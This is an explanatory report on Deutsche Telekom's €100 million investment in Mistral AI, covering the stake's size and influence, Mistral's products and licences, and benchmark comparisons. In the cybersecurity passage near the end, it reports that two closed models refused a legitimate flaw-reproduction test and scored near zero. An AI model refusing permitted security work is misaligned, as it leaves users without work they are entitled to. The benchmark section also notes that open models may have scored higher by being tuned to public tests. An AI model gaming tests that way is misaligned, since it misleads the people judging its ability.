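# Deutsche Telekom's investment in Mistral AI

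## What happened in November 2026, and who are the two companies?

On 19 November 2026 Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications group, said that it had invested €100 million in Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models. The money came from the T.Capital Tech Fund, part of the group's investment arm, T.Capital. Telekom described the investment as a first step towards a strategic partnership, through which the two companies plan to help German businesses and public bodies adopt AI. Telekom would provide computing centres and a large customer base, and Mistral would provide the models. Most other details, including what the partnership will sell, are still open.

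The news magazine *Der Spiegel* first reported the investment. Telekom then confirmed it on request, according to a dpa news agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Deutsche Telekom beteiligt sich an Mistral AI*. Telekom also issued a German press release that day. *Deutsche Telekom's T.Capital puts EUR 100 million into Mistral AI's Series D*, an item on the company-listings site TrustList, draws on that release. Mistral had not published its own notice when TrustList checked. Telekom bought its shares in Mistral's €3 billion Series D, the company's fourth lettered round of selling new shares to investors. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) had covered the round ten weeks earlier.

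Telecompaper's *Deutsche Telekom's T.Capital invests EUR 100 million in Mistral AI* describes the investment as "an initial step toward a future strategic partnership". Telekom has only promised the partnership so far, whereas T.Capital has usually announced its investments alongside more concrete plans to work together. When it invested in Decagon, which sells AI agents for customer service, Decagon (2025) announced a commercial pilot with Telekom in the same press release. When it bought into the drone maker Quantum Systems, Telekom was already forming a partnership to protect critical infrastructure, according to Leigers's *Deutsche Telekom strengthens its commitment to the defense sector*.

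### What the companies announced

The two companies plan to help businesses and public institutions in Germany introduce custom AI, especially in industry and in regulated sectors, according to the agency report in trend.at's *Deutsche Telekom steigt bei KI-Startup Mistral ein* (2026). In regulated sectors, such as banking and health care, the law sets extra rules on how organisations handle data and which outside suppliers they may rely on. According to Telecompaper, Mistral contributes its most capable models and its business software, while Telekom contributes "sovereign" infrastructure, customer relationships and experience in integration, which means connecting new software to a customer's existing databases, user accounts and security controls.

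"Made-to-measure" could mean training a model further on a customer's own records, letting an unchanged model search the customer's documents, or building a program around a model for one task. These options differ considerably in cost and in how much data the supplier has to handle, and the companies have not said which they mean.

The companies also have not given terms, products or dates, as TrustList noted on the day. Eight days later, Faisal (2026) wrote in *Deutsche Telekom Puts €100 Million Into Mistral to Bring Sovereign AI* that there was still no timetable or specific commercial deal. The published accounts don't mention a price for any joint service or any customer who has signed up for one.

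They contain no promise of exclusivity either, and both companies have other partners. Digital Watch's *Deutsche Telekom partners with OpenAI to expand advanced AI services across Europe* describes Telekom's agreement with OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, to bring AI services to millions of people in Europe from 2026. Mistral agreed with Microsoft in July 2026 to widen their alliance. That agreement, worth several billion euros according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, is meant to expand computing capacity in Europe and bring AI models into sensitive companies and public authorities. Telekom and Mistral now say they want to serve much the same customers, so an exclusive arrangement looks unlikely.

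Commentators have guessed at the missing details. TrustList expects Mistral's models to run in Telekom's German data centres and T-Systems, Telekom's subsidiary for business and public-sector IT, to sell them alongside its other services. That is a sensible inference from what each company brings. Faisal calls the arrangement the strongest distribution deal Mistral has signed, which seems inconsistent with his own observation that the companies have announced no commercial deals.

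One small product combines the two companies' work, and it predates the investment. In September 2026 Deutsche Telekom (2026) extended Voice AI Notes, a service that summarises phone calls for small and medium-sized businesses, to mobile phones. The service uses the Mistral Small 4 model to write the summaries. Telekom runs it in its own T Cloud, with data processed in European data centres, and has included the service in two business mobile plans since 5 October. Telekom evidently did not need a shareholding to use a Mistral model, so whatever the €100 million adds must go beyond that.

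### The reasons the executives gave

Ferri Abolhassan, who sits on Telekom's management board and runs T-Systems, said Europe's competitiveness depends on whether "we" can develop powerful AI and put it to use, and that businesses must be able to trust the technology and keep control of their data. Both trend.at and the Ostfriesen-Zeitung carried the remark. According to TrustList, he also called the Industrial AI Cloud, the AI computing service Telekom runs from its Munich data centre, a strong base for sovereign AI in Germany.

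Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, said the founders set up the company so that European firms could use capable AI under their full control, with their own data and on their own infrastructure. trend.at quotes him as saying that Mistral and Telekom together could bring such AI into German industry and public institutions on a large scale.

TrustList reports that Maneesh Sharma, a partner at the T.Capital Tech Fund, cited Mistral's potential to become one of the world's leading suppliers of AI to businesses as a reason to invest. If he is right, the shares could gain value even if the partnership achieves little.

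All three have something to sell, and none of them offered evidence that German customers are asking for this combination. Abolhassan also pointed to Telekom's computers, while Bergqvist pointed to the customer's. A joint offer could include both, but the two options give the customer different degrees of control.

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch is chief executive, Lample chief science officer and Lacroix chief technology officer. Mistral says large technology companies had begun to close off their work in 2022, and the founders wanted a European leader that would stay open. The company hired its first employee in June 2023, released its first model that September and reached 100 employees a year later. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, it now claims to be active in 20 countries and to support more than 125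 large customers, including Airbus, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and the bank HSBC.

The same report describes Mistral as presenting itself as a European counterweight to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Reuters reported in September that observers regard Mistral as Europe's best chance of a leading AI company, but that its American rivals are much larger, with investors then valuing Anthropic at nearly 40 times as much. Mistral responds that it is "in a different category". IT Finanzmagazin's *Mistral eröffnet Hub in München* (2026) explains that customers can obtain the model and run it on their own machines, where Mistral does not see their data. This would give customers more control, but it does not show whether Mistral's models are as good as its rivals'.

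Mistral opened its German office in Munich on 28 September 2026, seven weeks before Telekom's announcement. IT Finanzmagazin reported that the company had about 30 employees in Germany and planned to have about 100 by the end of 2027. The office houses research teams and engineers who work directly with customers, and it specialises in what Mistral calls physics AI. To predict how a car body crumples or how air flows round it, engineers usually run a simulation that divides the object or the air into many small cells and calculates the forces on each, moment by moment. One run can take days. A physics model is trained on such calculations and then estimates the result for a new design much faster.

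Much of the expertise came from Emmi AI, a start-up from Linz, Austria, that Mistral bought in May 2026. The purchase brought in more than 30 physicists, researchers and engineers. According to Mistral's *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026), the Munich teams work with BMW on crash simulations and with Siemens Energy on industrial uses of AI. With the Technical University of Munich, they are trying to predict a car's aerodynamics in real time by combining live wind tunnel measurements with earlier simulations.

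Mistral already has direct access to some of Germany's largest manufacturers. A staff of 30, or even 100, can work closely with a few big companies but would struggle to do so with hundreds of mid-sized firms and local authorities. Telekom's sales and integration staff could provide the extra people needed, though neither company has said this.

### Telekom

Telekom is based in Bonn. Decagon, a company it has invested in, described it as the world's largest telecommunications provider by revenue, with hundreds of millions of mobile customers. Much of its business is outside Germany. It owns Magenta in Austria and a majority of T-Mobile US, which it kept in 2025 even after selling €1.3 billion worth of shares, according to its annual report. The company grew out of the state postal service, and the German state has long been its largest shareholder, directly and through its development bank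 KfW.

T-Systems, which runs computer systems for companies and public authorities, is the important part of the group for the Mistral partnership. Telekom's telephone business bills many firms, but T-Systems has the people who would install a model, connect it to a customer's records and take responsibility for it when it fails. Telekom also has the AI data centre in Munich, which it opened in February 2026 and is now expanding.

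T.Capital, the fund that bought the Mistral shares, is a separate operation. It manages more than €2 billion for the group, trend.at reports, and invests in early- and late-stage companies whose business fits with Telekom's. It will not be responsible for making the partnership work. That task would presumably fall to T-Systems, whose head, Abolhassan, spoke for Telekom's board on the day.

### Where a model runs, and who controls it

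A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Its developer trains it by running a program that repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. The computer takes the user's text, uses the weights to calculate which word fragment should come next, adds it and repeats the calculation. After the large job of training is finished, inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, so an organisation that builds AI into its daily work needs a dependable place to run it.

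The supplier of a closed model chooses where it runs. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models. Customers send text over the network and receive an answer, so their text leaves the building and the supplier can end the service. Mensch emphasised the second risk in Munich. "Access to model IP can be turned off very quickly," IT Finanzmagazin quotes him as saying; by "model IP" he meant the models themselves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, subject to a licence. The licence may limit commercial use, but the supplier cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine.

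Mistral promises German customers models on their own infrastructure, "with full auditability and no data leaving the organization". The data stays inside the organization if the customer runs the model on premises, meaning on computers it owns or controls, and does not connect it to outside services. If Telekom runs the model in Munich, the customer's data goes to Telekom, and a contract and European law protect it. This matters little for call summaries, since Telekom carries the calls anyway, but a manufacturer might be more concerned about its design files. Access to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, lets a customer test the model thoroughly and keep a fixed version of it, but nobody can yet tell from the weights why a model gave a particular answer.

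Many organisations do not want to run their own computers, so they rent capacity from a hyperscaler, one of the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Because all three have data centres in Europe, storing data in Germany is not enough to set Telekom apart. Telekom differs from them in who owns the data centres and which governments can give the owner orders.

Sovereign AI, strictly defined, is AI whose data, models and computers the user or its country can control without a foreign supplier's consent. Sellers use the term much more loosely, sometimes for little more than storing data in Europe. Forkast, a news site, has argued that Mistral's version amounts to keeping data in the right place and complying with the rules, and falls short of technological independence because the hardware is American. Mensch conceded to his audience in Munich that the chips still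 come from the United States, and that the alternative to American suppliers he offers customers covers only services.

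## How large is the stake, and what influence does it bring?

Telekom paid €100 million for just under 0.5% of Mistral. Neither company has published the percentage, but it can be calculated from the price at which Mistral sold shares in September 2026. It stays below 1% under any realistic assumption about the deal. Telekom has not announced a committee seat, a veto or any other special right.

### The Series D and its investors

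On 8 September 2026 Mistral said it had raised €3 billion at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion. That valuation includes the €3 billion, so the investors together received about a seventh of the company.

Samsung Electronics led the round, with two co-leads, the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity, an American investment firm that already held shares. Lead investors usually negotiate the price and terms, which smaller investors then accept or decline. Mistral did not say how much each of the three paid. In July, Reuters' *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation* relayed a *Financial Times* report that Samsung might invest about €1 billion. That would have bought almost 5% of the company, ten times Telekom's share.

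The Scaleup Europe Fund holds roughly €5 billion. According to TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, the European Commission set it up so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, and chose the Swedish investment firm EQT to manage it.

Mistral named 23 investors in its press release, which StorageNewsletter reproduced in *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026).

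| Type of investor | European | American | Asian or active from several regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and technology companies | ASML (Netherlands) | Nvidia, Salesforce Ventures | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) |
| States and publicly backed funds | Scaleup Europe Fund (EU), Bpifrance (France), Grand Duchy of Luxembourg | | |
| Banks and asset managers | BNP Paribas CIB and Carmignac (France), Belfius (Belgium) | Funds and accounts managed by BlackRock | |
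| Private equity and venture capital | Eurazeo and Korelya Capital (France), Phoenix Court's Solar fund (UK) | PSG Equity, Advent, a16z, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Hillspire | Index Ventures, Headline, DST Global |

TNW says Mistral's backers suit its sales argument, because manufacturers, rather than American venture capital firms, led its last two rounds. But nine of the 23 listed investors are American, including Nvidia, whose chips Mistral depends on. Microsoft, another shareholder, did not invest in this round. Without the individual amounts, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the €3 billion came from Europe.

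The Series D round was much larger than any of Mistral's earlier rounds. Mistral's law firm, Orrick (2026), lists €105 million in June 2023, €385 million that December, €600 million in June 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025. The Series D brings the total to about €5.8 billion, or $6.7 billion. StorageNewsletter puts Mistral's total funding above $7.5 billion. That figure probably includes a loan, since TNW reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks for a data centre outside Paris, which is close to the difference between the two totals.

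### Telekom's share of the company

Telekom is not on the September list. Telecompaper and *Deutsche Telekom investiert 100 Millionen Euro in KI-Anbieter Mistral* (2026), on FinanzNachrichten.de, both say it invested through a Series D round. The agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung calls the round "new" and describes September's separately. T.Capital may have bought in September without being named, or Mistral may have kept the round open and sold T.Capital shares later, as start-ups often do. Neither company has said which, so it is unknown whether the €100 million is part of the €3 billion or in addition to it.

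Whether Telekom's money was part of the round or came on top of it hardly affects the size of the stake. If it was part of the round, Telekom owns €100 million of €21 billion, or 0.476%. If it came on top, Mistral is worth €21.1 billion after the purchase and the stake is 0.474%. Both figures are slightly too high because Mistral put its valuation at "more than" €21 billion.

Both also assume that T.Capital paid the September price. A later buyer might have paid more, and at a valuation of €30 billion, €100 million would buy only 0.33%. It would have bought 1% only at a valuation of €10 billion, which is less than investors accepted a year earlier.

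Special terms are harder to rule out. Investors in start-ups often get preference shares, which entitle them to be paid back before founders and employees if the company is sold at a low price. Such terms could make T.Capital's stake safer than ordinary shares of the same percentage, but would not by themselves bring more votes.

The €100 million is about 3.3% of the Series D and up to 5% of the more than €2 billion that T.Capital manages.

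### What ASML received for thirteen times the money

The best available comparison is the chip-equipment maker ASML, another industrial company that bought shares in Mistral and announced a partnership with it. In September 2025 ASML (2025) said it was investing €1.3 billion in Mistral's Series C. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) gives the round's post-money valuation as €11.7 billion. ASML therefore supplied about three quarters of the money and received 1.3/11.7, or about 11%, of the company. ASML calculated its share on a fully diluted basis, which also counts shares that employees and others could still claim, for example through options. The purchase made it Mistral's main shareholder, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025).

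Mistral issued new shares in the Series D, which reduced the existing shares to about 86% of the company. If ASML had bought none of the new shares, its stake would have fallen from 11.1% to about 9.5%. But it did buy some, for a sum that neither company has published, so its actual stake is probably somewhat higher. Keeping 11.1% would have cost it about €333 million.

ASML has still done well on its first purchase. Mistral's valuation rose by about 80% between the two rounds, but €3 billion of the increase was cash from the new investors. If Mistral issued few other shares in between, its share price rose by a little over half, as the company's value went from €11.7 billion after the Series C to €18 billion before the Series D. That makes ASML's original €1.3 billion investment worth about €2 billion, and means Telekom got about a third fewer shares per euro than ASML had a year earlier.

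ASML, Mistral's largest new investor of 2025, received a seat on the company's Strategic Committee, which is held by ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen. ASML describes the role as advisory, covering Mistral's future strategy and technology decisions, and announced no decision-making power.

Telekom has not announced a committee seat like ASML's. Libre Mercado's *Deutsche Telekom entra en la 'startup' de IA Mistral* (2026) reports Telekom's statement at length, including the plans for German industry and the investors' confidence in Mistral, but mentions no committee seat, observer or veto. A private agreement could still contain such a right, but Telekom probably did not get a seat. ASML publicised its own on the day it invested, and Telekom would have had good reason to do the same, since a seat would have made the "strategic partnership" more convincing.

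### What a holding below 1% can do

Telekom's stake is too small to block a decision by vote. In many companies, the largest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the articles of association, need two thirds of the votes, so a shareholder with just over a third can stop them. Telekom would need about 70 times its present holding to do so. Mistral's rules may differ, and founders sometimes hold shares with extra votes, which would weaken a small investor further. If Mistral decided to favour another German partner, raise its prices or stop releasing the weights of its best models, Telekom could prevent it only through a commercial contract that ruled it out.

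Even a small investor can learn things that an ordinary customer does not. Shareholders in private companies usually receive accounts, and their agreements often entitle them to regular reports on sales and spending. Before T-Systems builds services on Mistral's models, Telekom could use such reports to judge whether Mistral can afford to keep developing them. How much information Telekom receives depends on an agreement that the companies have not published.

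The investment may also give Telekom easier access to Mistral's managers. Maneesh Sharma of the T.Capital Tech Fund said the investment created interesting opportunities with Deutsche Telekom, Libre Mercado reports. Telekom's customer base probably gets it more attention from Mistral than its shares do, because Mistral has more than twenty other investors and most of them cannot sell Mistral's software to German companies.

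The third possible benefit is a signal to customers. Libre Mercado quotes a remark that T.Capital's investment is "a clear signal", apparently attributing it to Ferri Abolhassan. Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, is the more plausible speaker, since the remark begins with "We created Mistral" and other reports attribute the same passage to him. A cautious hospital or local authority may well be more willing to consider a young French supplier once Telekom has invested in it. But the sum is small for a group of Telekom's size, and a promise to buy a fixed amount of Mistral's software, or to support it for ten years, would be better evidence that the service will last.

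### Whether the price was high

Mistral publishes little about its finances, so outsiders have to judge the price by its projected annual recurring revenue, which is current income from subscriptions and contracts scaled up to a full year. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Bergqvist told Reuters the company was on track for $1 billion by the end of 2026. A company that earns $83 million from such contracts in December can report about $1 billion, even if it took in much less over the year. Investors valued Mistral at €21 billion, then about $24 billion, which is about 24 times the annual recurring revenue it expected to reach by the end of the year and a higher multiple of what it was earning in September.

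OpenAI and Anthropic offer a rough comparison. Landauro and Howcroft gave OpenAI's valuation in September as $852 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since aimed for a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its latest private fundraising plans, and also reports annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November.

Anthropic's shares began trading in New York on 19 November, the day Telekom confirmed its investment in Mistral. They closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). On 3 December, they were trading at about $122 and the company was worth nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

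| Company | Value | Yearly revenue used | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $24 billion, September 2026 | $1 billion, target for the end of 2026 | 24 |
| OpenAI, September valuation | $852 billion | $50 billion, annualised, end of November | 17 |
| OpenAI, latest target | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion, annualised, end of November | 25 |
| Anthropic | $2.2 trillion, 3 December 2026 | $68 billion, third-quarter revenue times four | 32 |

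Mistral's price looks ordinary for the industry by this measure, but the comparison is loose. Anthropic's multiple is based on the $17 billion in revenue that EconoTimes reports for July to September. Revenue was growing fast, so it was probably higher by December, which would make the true multiple lower. The multiple also depends on the number of shares. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), a Chinese market report from the same day, put Anthropic's value at only $1.57 trillion at a similar share price, which implies a much lower share count and a multiple of 23. The higher value fits the share count behind the ABC News figures.

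Anthropic's multiple also changed by almost half in two weeks. At its offering price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times the same revenue. Because the multiple can change so quickly, a similar one for Mistral is weak evidence that its price was right.

A high multiple makes sense only if revenue grows quickly. If investors eventually pay ten times revenue for Mistral, which would still be generous for most software companies, it would need about $2.4 billion of yearly revenue just to match the Series D valuation. The multiple also depends on the kind of revenue. Mealha reports in *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* that Mistral is building data centres whose capacity it can rent to others. Renting out computers requires far more equipment for each euro of sales than licensing software does, so investors normally pay less for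 that revenue. Mistral has not said how much of the $1 billion will come from renting out capacity.

Anthropic was also worth nearly 40 times as much as Mistral in September and about 90 times as much by early December. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 in its stock-market offering, raising about $93.5 billion before costs (Anthropic, 2026). That is roughly 27 times the whole Series D, and Anthropic can spend it on the same kinds of chips and researchers Mistral needs.

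### What Telekom could gain or lose

Telekom's yearly revenue is well over €100 billion. If the Mistral shares became worthless, the loss would equal less than nine hours of that revenue, and doubling in value would bring an equal gain. Either result would matter to T.Capital, which has up to 5% of its assets at stake, but neither would significantly change Telekom's finances.

For Telekom to double its money, Mistral's valuation would have to more than double. If Mistral issued no more shares, it would have to be worth €42 billion. If it first sold another seventh of the company to new investors, Telekom's share would fall to about 0.41%, and Mistral would have to be worth €49 billion. More share sales seem likely. Mealha reports that Mistral is already spending €4 billion on data centres in France and elsewhere in Europe, €1 billion more than it raised in the Series D, and Arthur Mensch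 wants it to rely entirely on its own computing capacity in the long term. Mistral could borrow some of the money, but lenders have to be paid before shareholders if the company runs into trouble.

Telekom also has no obvious date for selling its stake. Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft in September that a stock-market listing was always an option, but that its timing was "still up in the air" and Mistral was not discussing one. To sell before a listing, T.Capital would have to find a private buyer or wait for another company to take over Mistral, and shareholder agreements often restrict private sales.

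## What does Mistral sell, and how do its models compare with the leading ones?

Mistral sells access to AI models, software for building products on them, and help adapting them to a customer's data. Its best model, Mistral Large 4, trails several Chinese models that anyone can download. On a broad independent test in late October 2026, it scored less than half as high as the best closed American models. It does better on coding, where it roughly matched the best Chinese models then available.

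### The product range

A general model takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. Mistral's *Models Overview* lists three current families of such models. Suppliers charge by the token, a word fragment, with separate prices for input and output.

| Model | Parameters | Licence | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | Mistral's own open-weight licence | $0.70 | $2.10 |
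| Small 4 | 119 billion | Apache 2.0 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| Ministral 3 | 14, 8 or 3 billion | Open weights | $0.20, $0.15 or $0.10 | The same |

Cornelißen (2026) reported the Large 4 prices in *Mistral Large 4* after the model's open release. The others come from Mistral's August 2026 price list, *Pricing*. At these rates, using Large 4 to read a 20-page report of about 10,000 tokens and write a short summary costs less than one cent. Small 4 costs about a fifth of a cent for the same task. Reasoning raises the cost because customers also pay for the tokens a model generates while working towards an answer. On some services, Mistral charges 75% more for guaranteed service levels, premium support and control over the region where data is processed.

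LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called the cost of running Large 4 the model's biggest flaw when the preview came out. Mistral then listed the model at $1.36 and $4.18 but offered it at half that, and the half price has more or less become standard.

Each specialist model does one kind of work. OCR 4.1 turns scanned documents into text, marks each paragraph's position on the page and gives a confidence score for each block. It costs $4 per 1,000 pages. The Voxtral models transcribe speech, label who is speaking and read text aloud. In August, transcription cost $0.003 a minute, or 18 cents an hour, with a version that Mistral has since replaced. Timestral forecasts series of numbers, such as daily sales. Mistral's *Research* also lists Robostral Navigate, which steers robots by camera, and Shieldstral, which checks text and images against a customer's own content rules.

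Customers can also pay for a custom model. Forge, which Mistral launched in March 2026, offers them the software that Mistral used to train Large 4. Usually, the customer collects examples of a task with the right answers, training adjusts the model's weights until it reproduces those answers, and the customer tests it on examples it has not seen. Forge is not on the August price list, so Mistral presumably negotiates each contract. The list does include a much simpler service that trains a small model to sort text into categories, for example to spot fraud. It costs $1 per million tokens of training data and $2 a month for storage.

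Mistral Studio, launched in October 2025, is for building agents. An agent is a program in which a model picks the next step, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result and carries on. Each web search or code run costs three cents on top of the tokens, so ten searches add 30 cents, far more than the text of a typical summary costs. Mistral also sells a finished agent, Vibe, for programming and long office tasks.

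### The open release of Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 6 October 2026. It put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, on 29 October. *Welcome Le Chonk* (merve, 2026) announced the release on Hugging Face's blog, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered it the same day. "Chonk" is internet slang for a very fat cat, and the nickname refers to a joke from June, when fans invented an enormous Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat" and posted fake test results for it.

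Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) describes how the model routes each token through four of 128 "experts", or groups of parameters, plus one that every token uses. About 49 billion of the 1,050 billion parameters are active for any one token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and the computer has to keep all of them loaded.

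Cornelißen reports that the full version of Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and a compressed version needs four GB300s. Small 4 runs on two older H200s, according to Hugging Face's *Model Catalog*. Large 4 is free to download, but few mid-sized companies own a machine that could run it, so most would have to rent one or use a copy hosted by someone else.

### What the licences allow

Mistral releases Small 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Companies may download the model, change it and sell products built on it without paying Mistral or asking permission, as long as they pass on the licence text and a few notices. Telekom's call-summary service uses Small 4, so Telekom could have built the service without a contract with Mistral.

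The licence for Large 4 is also short, and it lets companies use, change, retrain and pass on the model, commercially or otherwise. But a company that sells "Model as a Service", or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. Cornelißen explains that the term covers businesses whose customers access the model through a hosted connection and largely control its inputs.

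| Planned use of Large 4 | Contract with Mistral needed? |
|---|---|
| Searching a company's own documents or helping its programmers | No |
| Selling software in which the model performs fixed functions | No |
| Selling customers open access to a hosted copy | Yes |

The licence is unclear about products that let customers type almost anything. Its test is whether customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", but it does not define that phrase.

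T-Systems would fall under the exception if it sold open access to Large 4 from a Telekom data centre. Because the clause includes affiliates, this could also affect how the rest of the group may use the model. Mistral can therefore decide who resells its best model, and a partnership contract would be an obvious place to grant that right. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires a contract only from hosting companies whose group revenue exceeds $20 million, which exempts small hosts but would not help Telekom.

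Other products require a contract from the start. Mistral lets customers run its document reader on their own machines, but the price list does not mark the model as open. Mistral's *Additional Terms* require an order form before customers may use its products on their own infrastructure. The terms have also varied by model. Mistral's *Model weights*, a page from October 2025, listed earlier Mistral Large models under a research licence and directed commercial users to its sales team.

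An open licence is also useful when Mistral retires a model. The company released Medium 3.5 in April 2026 and by mid-November had marked it as deprecated, along with Large 3, which was less than a year old. A hospital that has spent months testing one version may not want to repeat the work so soon. With the weights on its own computers, it can keep using that version for as long as it likes.

### The distance to the best models

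Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* groups them under knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Of the two coding tests, FrontierCode 2.0 checks whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's change, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has the model complete tasks by typing commands into a computer.

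The preview of Large 4 scored 38 on an older version of the index, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced that version with the fifth, and the preview fell to 25. *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (Le Fil IA, 2026), a summary written by AI agents, adds that 60% of the new tests use private questions or secret answers. A dozen open models lost 12 to 16 points, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

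Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, so open models' old scores may have come partly from tuning to public tests. But Artificial Analysis also changed the tests, and the new ones may be harder in ways that hurt weaker models most. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The finished Large 4 reached 26. The figures below date from the end of October. In the two coding columns, the open models' scores come mostly from Mistral's own charts.

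| Model | Type | Intelligence Index, version 5 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Open, French | 26 | 19.7% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open, Chinese | 32 | 19.3% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Open, Chinese | 32 | 17.8% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Open, Chinese | – | 17.3% | 21% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Open, Chinese | – | – | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed, American | 58 | 46% | – |
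| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Closed, American | 59 | – | – |

Large 4 beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 on both coding tests that count towards the Intelligence Index, leading DeepSeek by ten points on Terminal-Bench, but finished six points behind each of them overall. It must therefore have scored lower than they did on knowledge work, science or general questions. Many of the customers Telekom has in mind would use a model to handle documents and office procedures, which resemble the knowledge-work tests more than the coding ones.

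Mistral's claim to have the best open coding model held for only a few days, if at all. Moonshot had already announced Kimi K3.1 Pro when Large 4 came out, and has since released it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Large 4 is further behind, judging by its score on Terminal-Bench, which is 26 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro's, but nobody seems to have estimated its lag in months.

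Programmers' preferences are consistent with the test results. Mistral published comparisons by Surge, a company that hires people to judge model output. The judges saw two anonymous answers to a coding request and chose the better one. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 64% of cases and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 56%, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78%.

Small leads in such charts deserve little weight. A coding score depends on both the model and the "harness", the surrounding program that gives it tools and feeds back results. In *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Franzen (2026) found that one coding leaderboard looked different from Mistral's chart when it showed each model in its best published set-up. Mistral's combined coding score also fell from 49.8% at the preview to 48% at the open release, even though its Terminal-Bench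 result rose by 13 points. Either another part of the score fell or the method changed.

Artificial Analysis measured Large 4 at 161 tokens a second, and only two models in its comparison were faster. Large 4 also needs 47% fewer tokens than GLM-5.3 to reach about the same coding score. An average task from the Intelligence Index costs $2.06 with Large 4, $5.01 with GLM-5.3 and $0.60 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so a customer who looks only at price and general ability would choose DeepSeek.

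### Whether the gap matters for industrial work

Mistral (2026) argues that companies now build AI systems from several models rather than one: a strong model for difficult reasoning, a cheap one for large volumes of routine work, and others trained on the companies' own knowledge. A manufacturer that wants to sort fault reports, for example, needs a model that can interpret its part numbers and abbreviations, which appear in no public training data. The model does not need to be able to answer research questions in physics. A smaller model trained on 50,000 old reports may well do the sorting better than a stronger one trained on none.

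Model size can matter very little for such tasks. The largest Timestral model has 209 million parameters, about one five-thousandth as many as Large 4, and can run on modest hardware. A general index is almost no help in choosing a model to read invoices or transcribe calls, so a customer should compare error rates on its own documents and recordings.

In cybersecurity, the stronger model is sometimes useless because it refuses the task. On a test of reproducing a real security flaw and then repairing it, the Large 4 preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused and scored near zero. A security team that has the weights can decide for itself which requests are legitimate. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral is pitching the model to businesses that fear losing access to closed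 AI. But Large 4's lead over other open models is doubtful. On the wider Cyber Index, which covers finding, reproducing and repairing flaws, Mistral's own chart shows it at 51%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%.

The main reason to use the strongest model is to run agents. An agent may take dozens of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes a 50-step task without error about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that drops to 36%. Agents can correct some of their mistakes, but stronger models are usually better at that too. In software development, a model that scores 19.7% on FrontierCode rather than 46% leaves an engineer many more changes to correct or rewrite, and an engineer's time costs far more than tokens.

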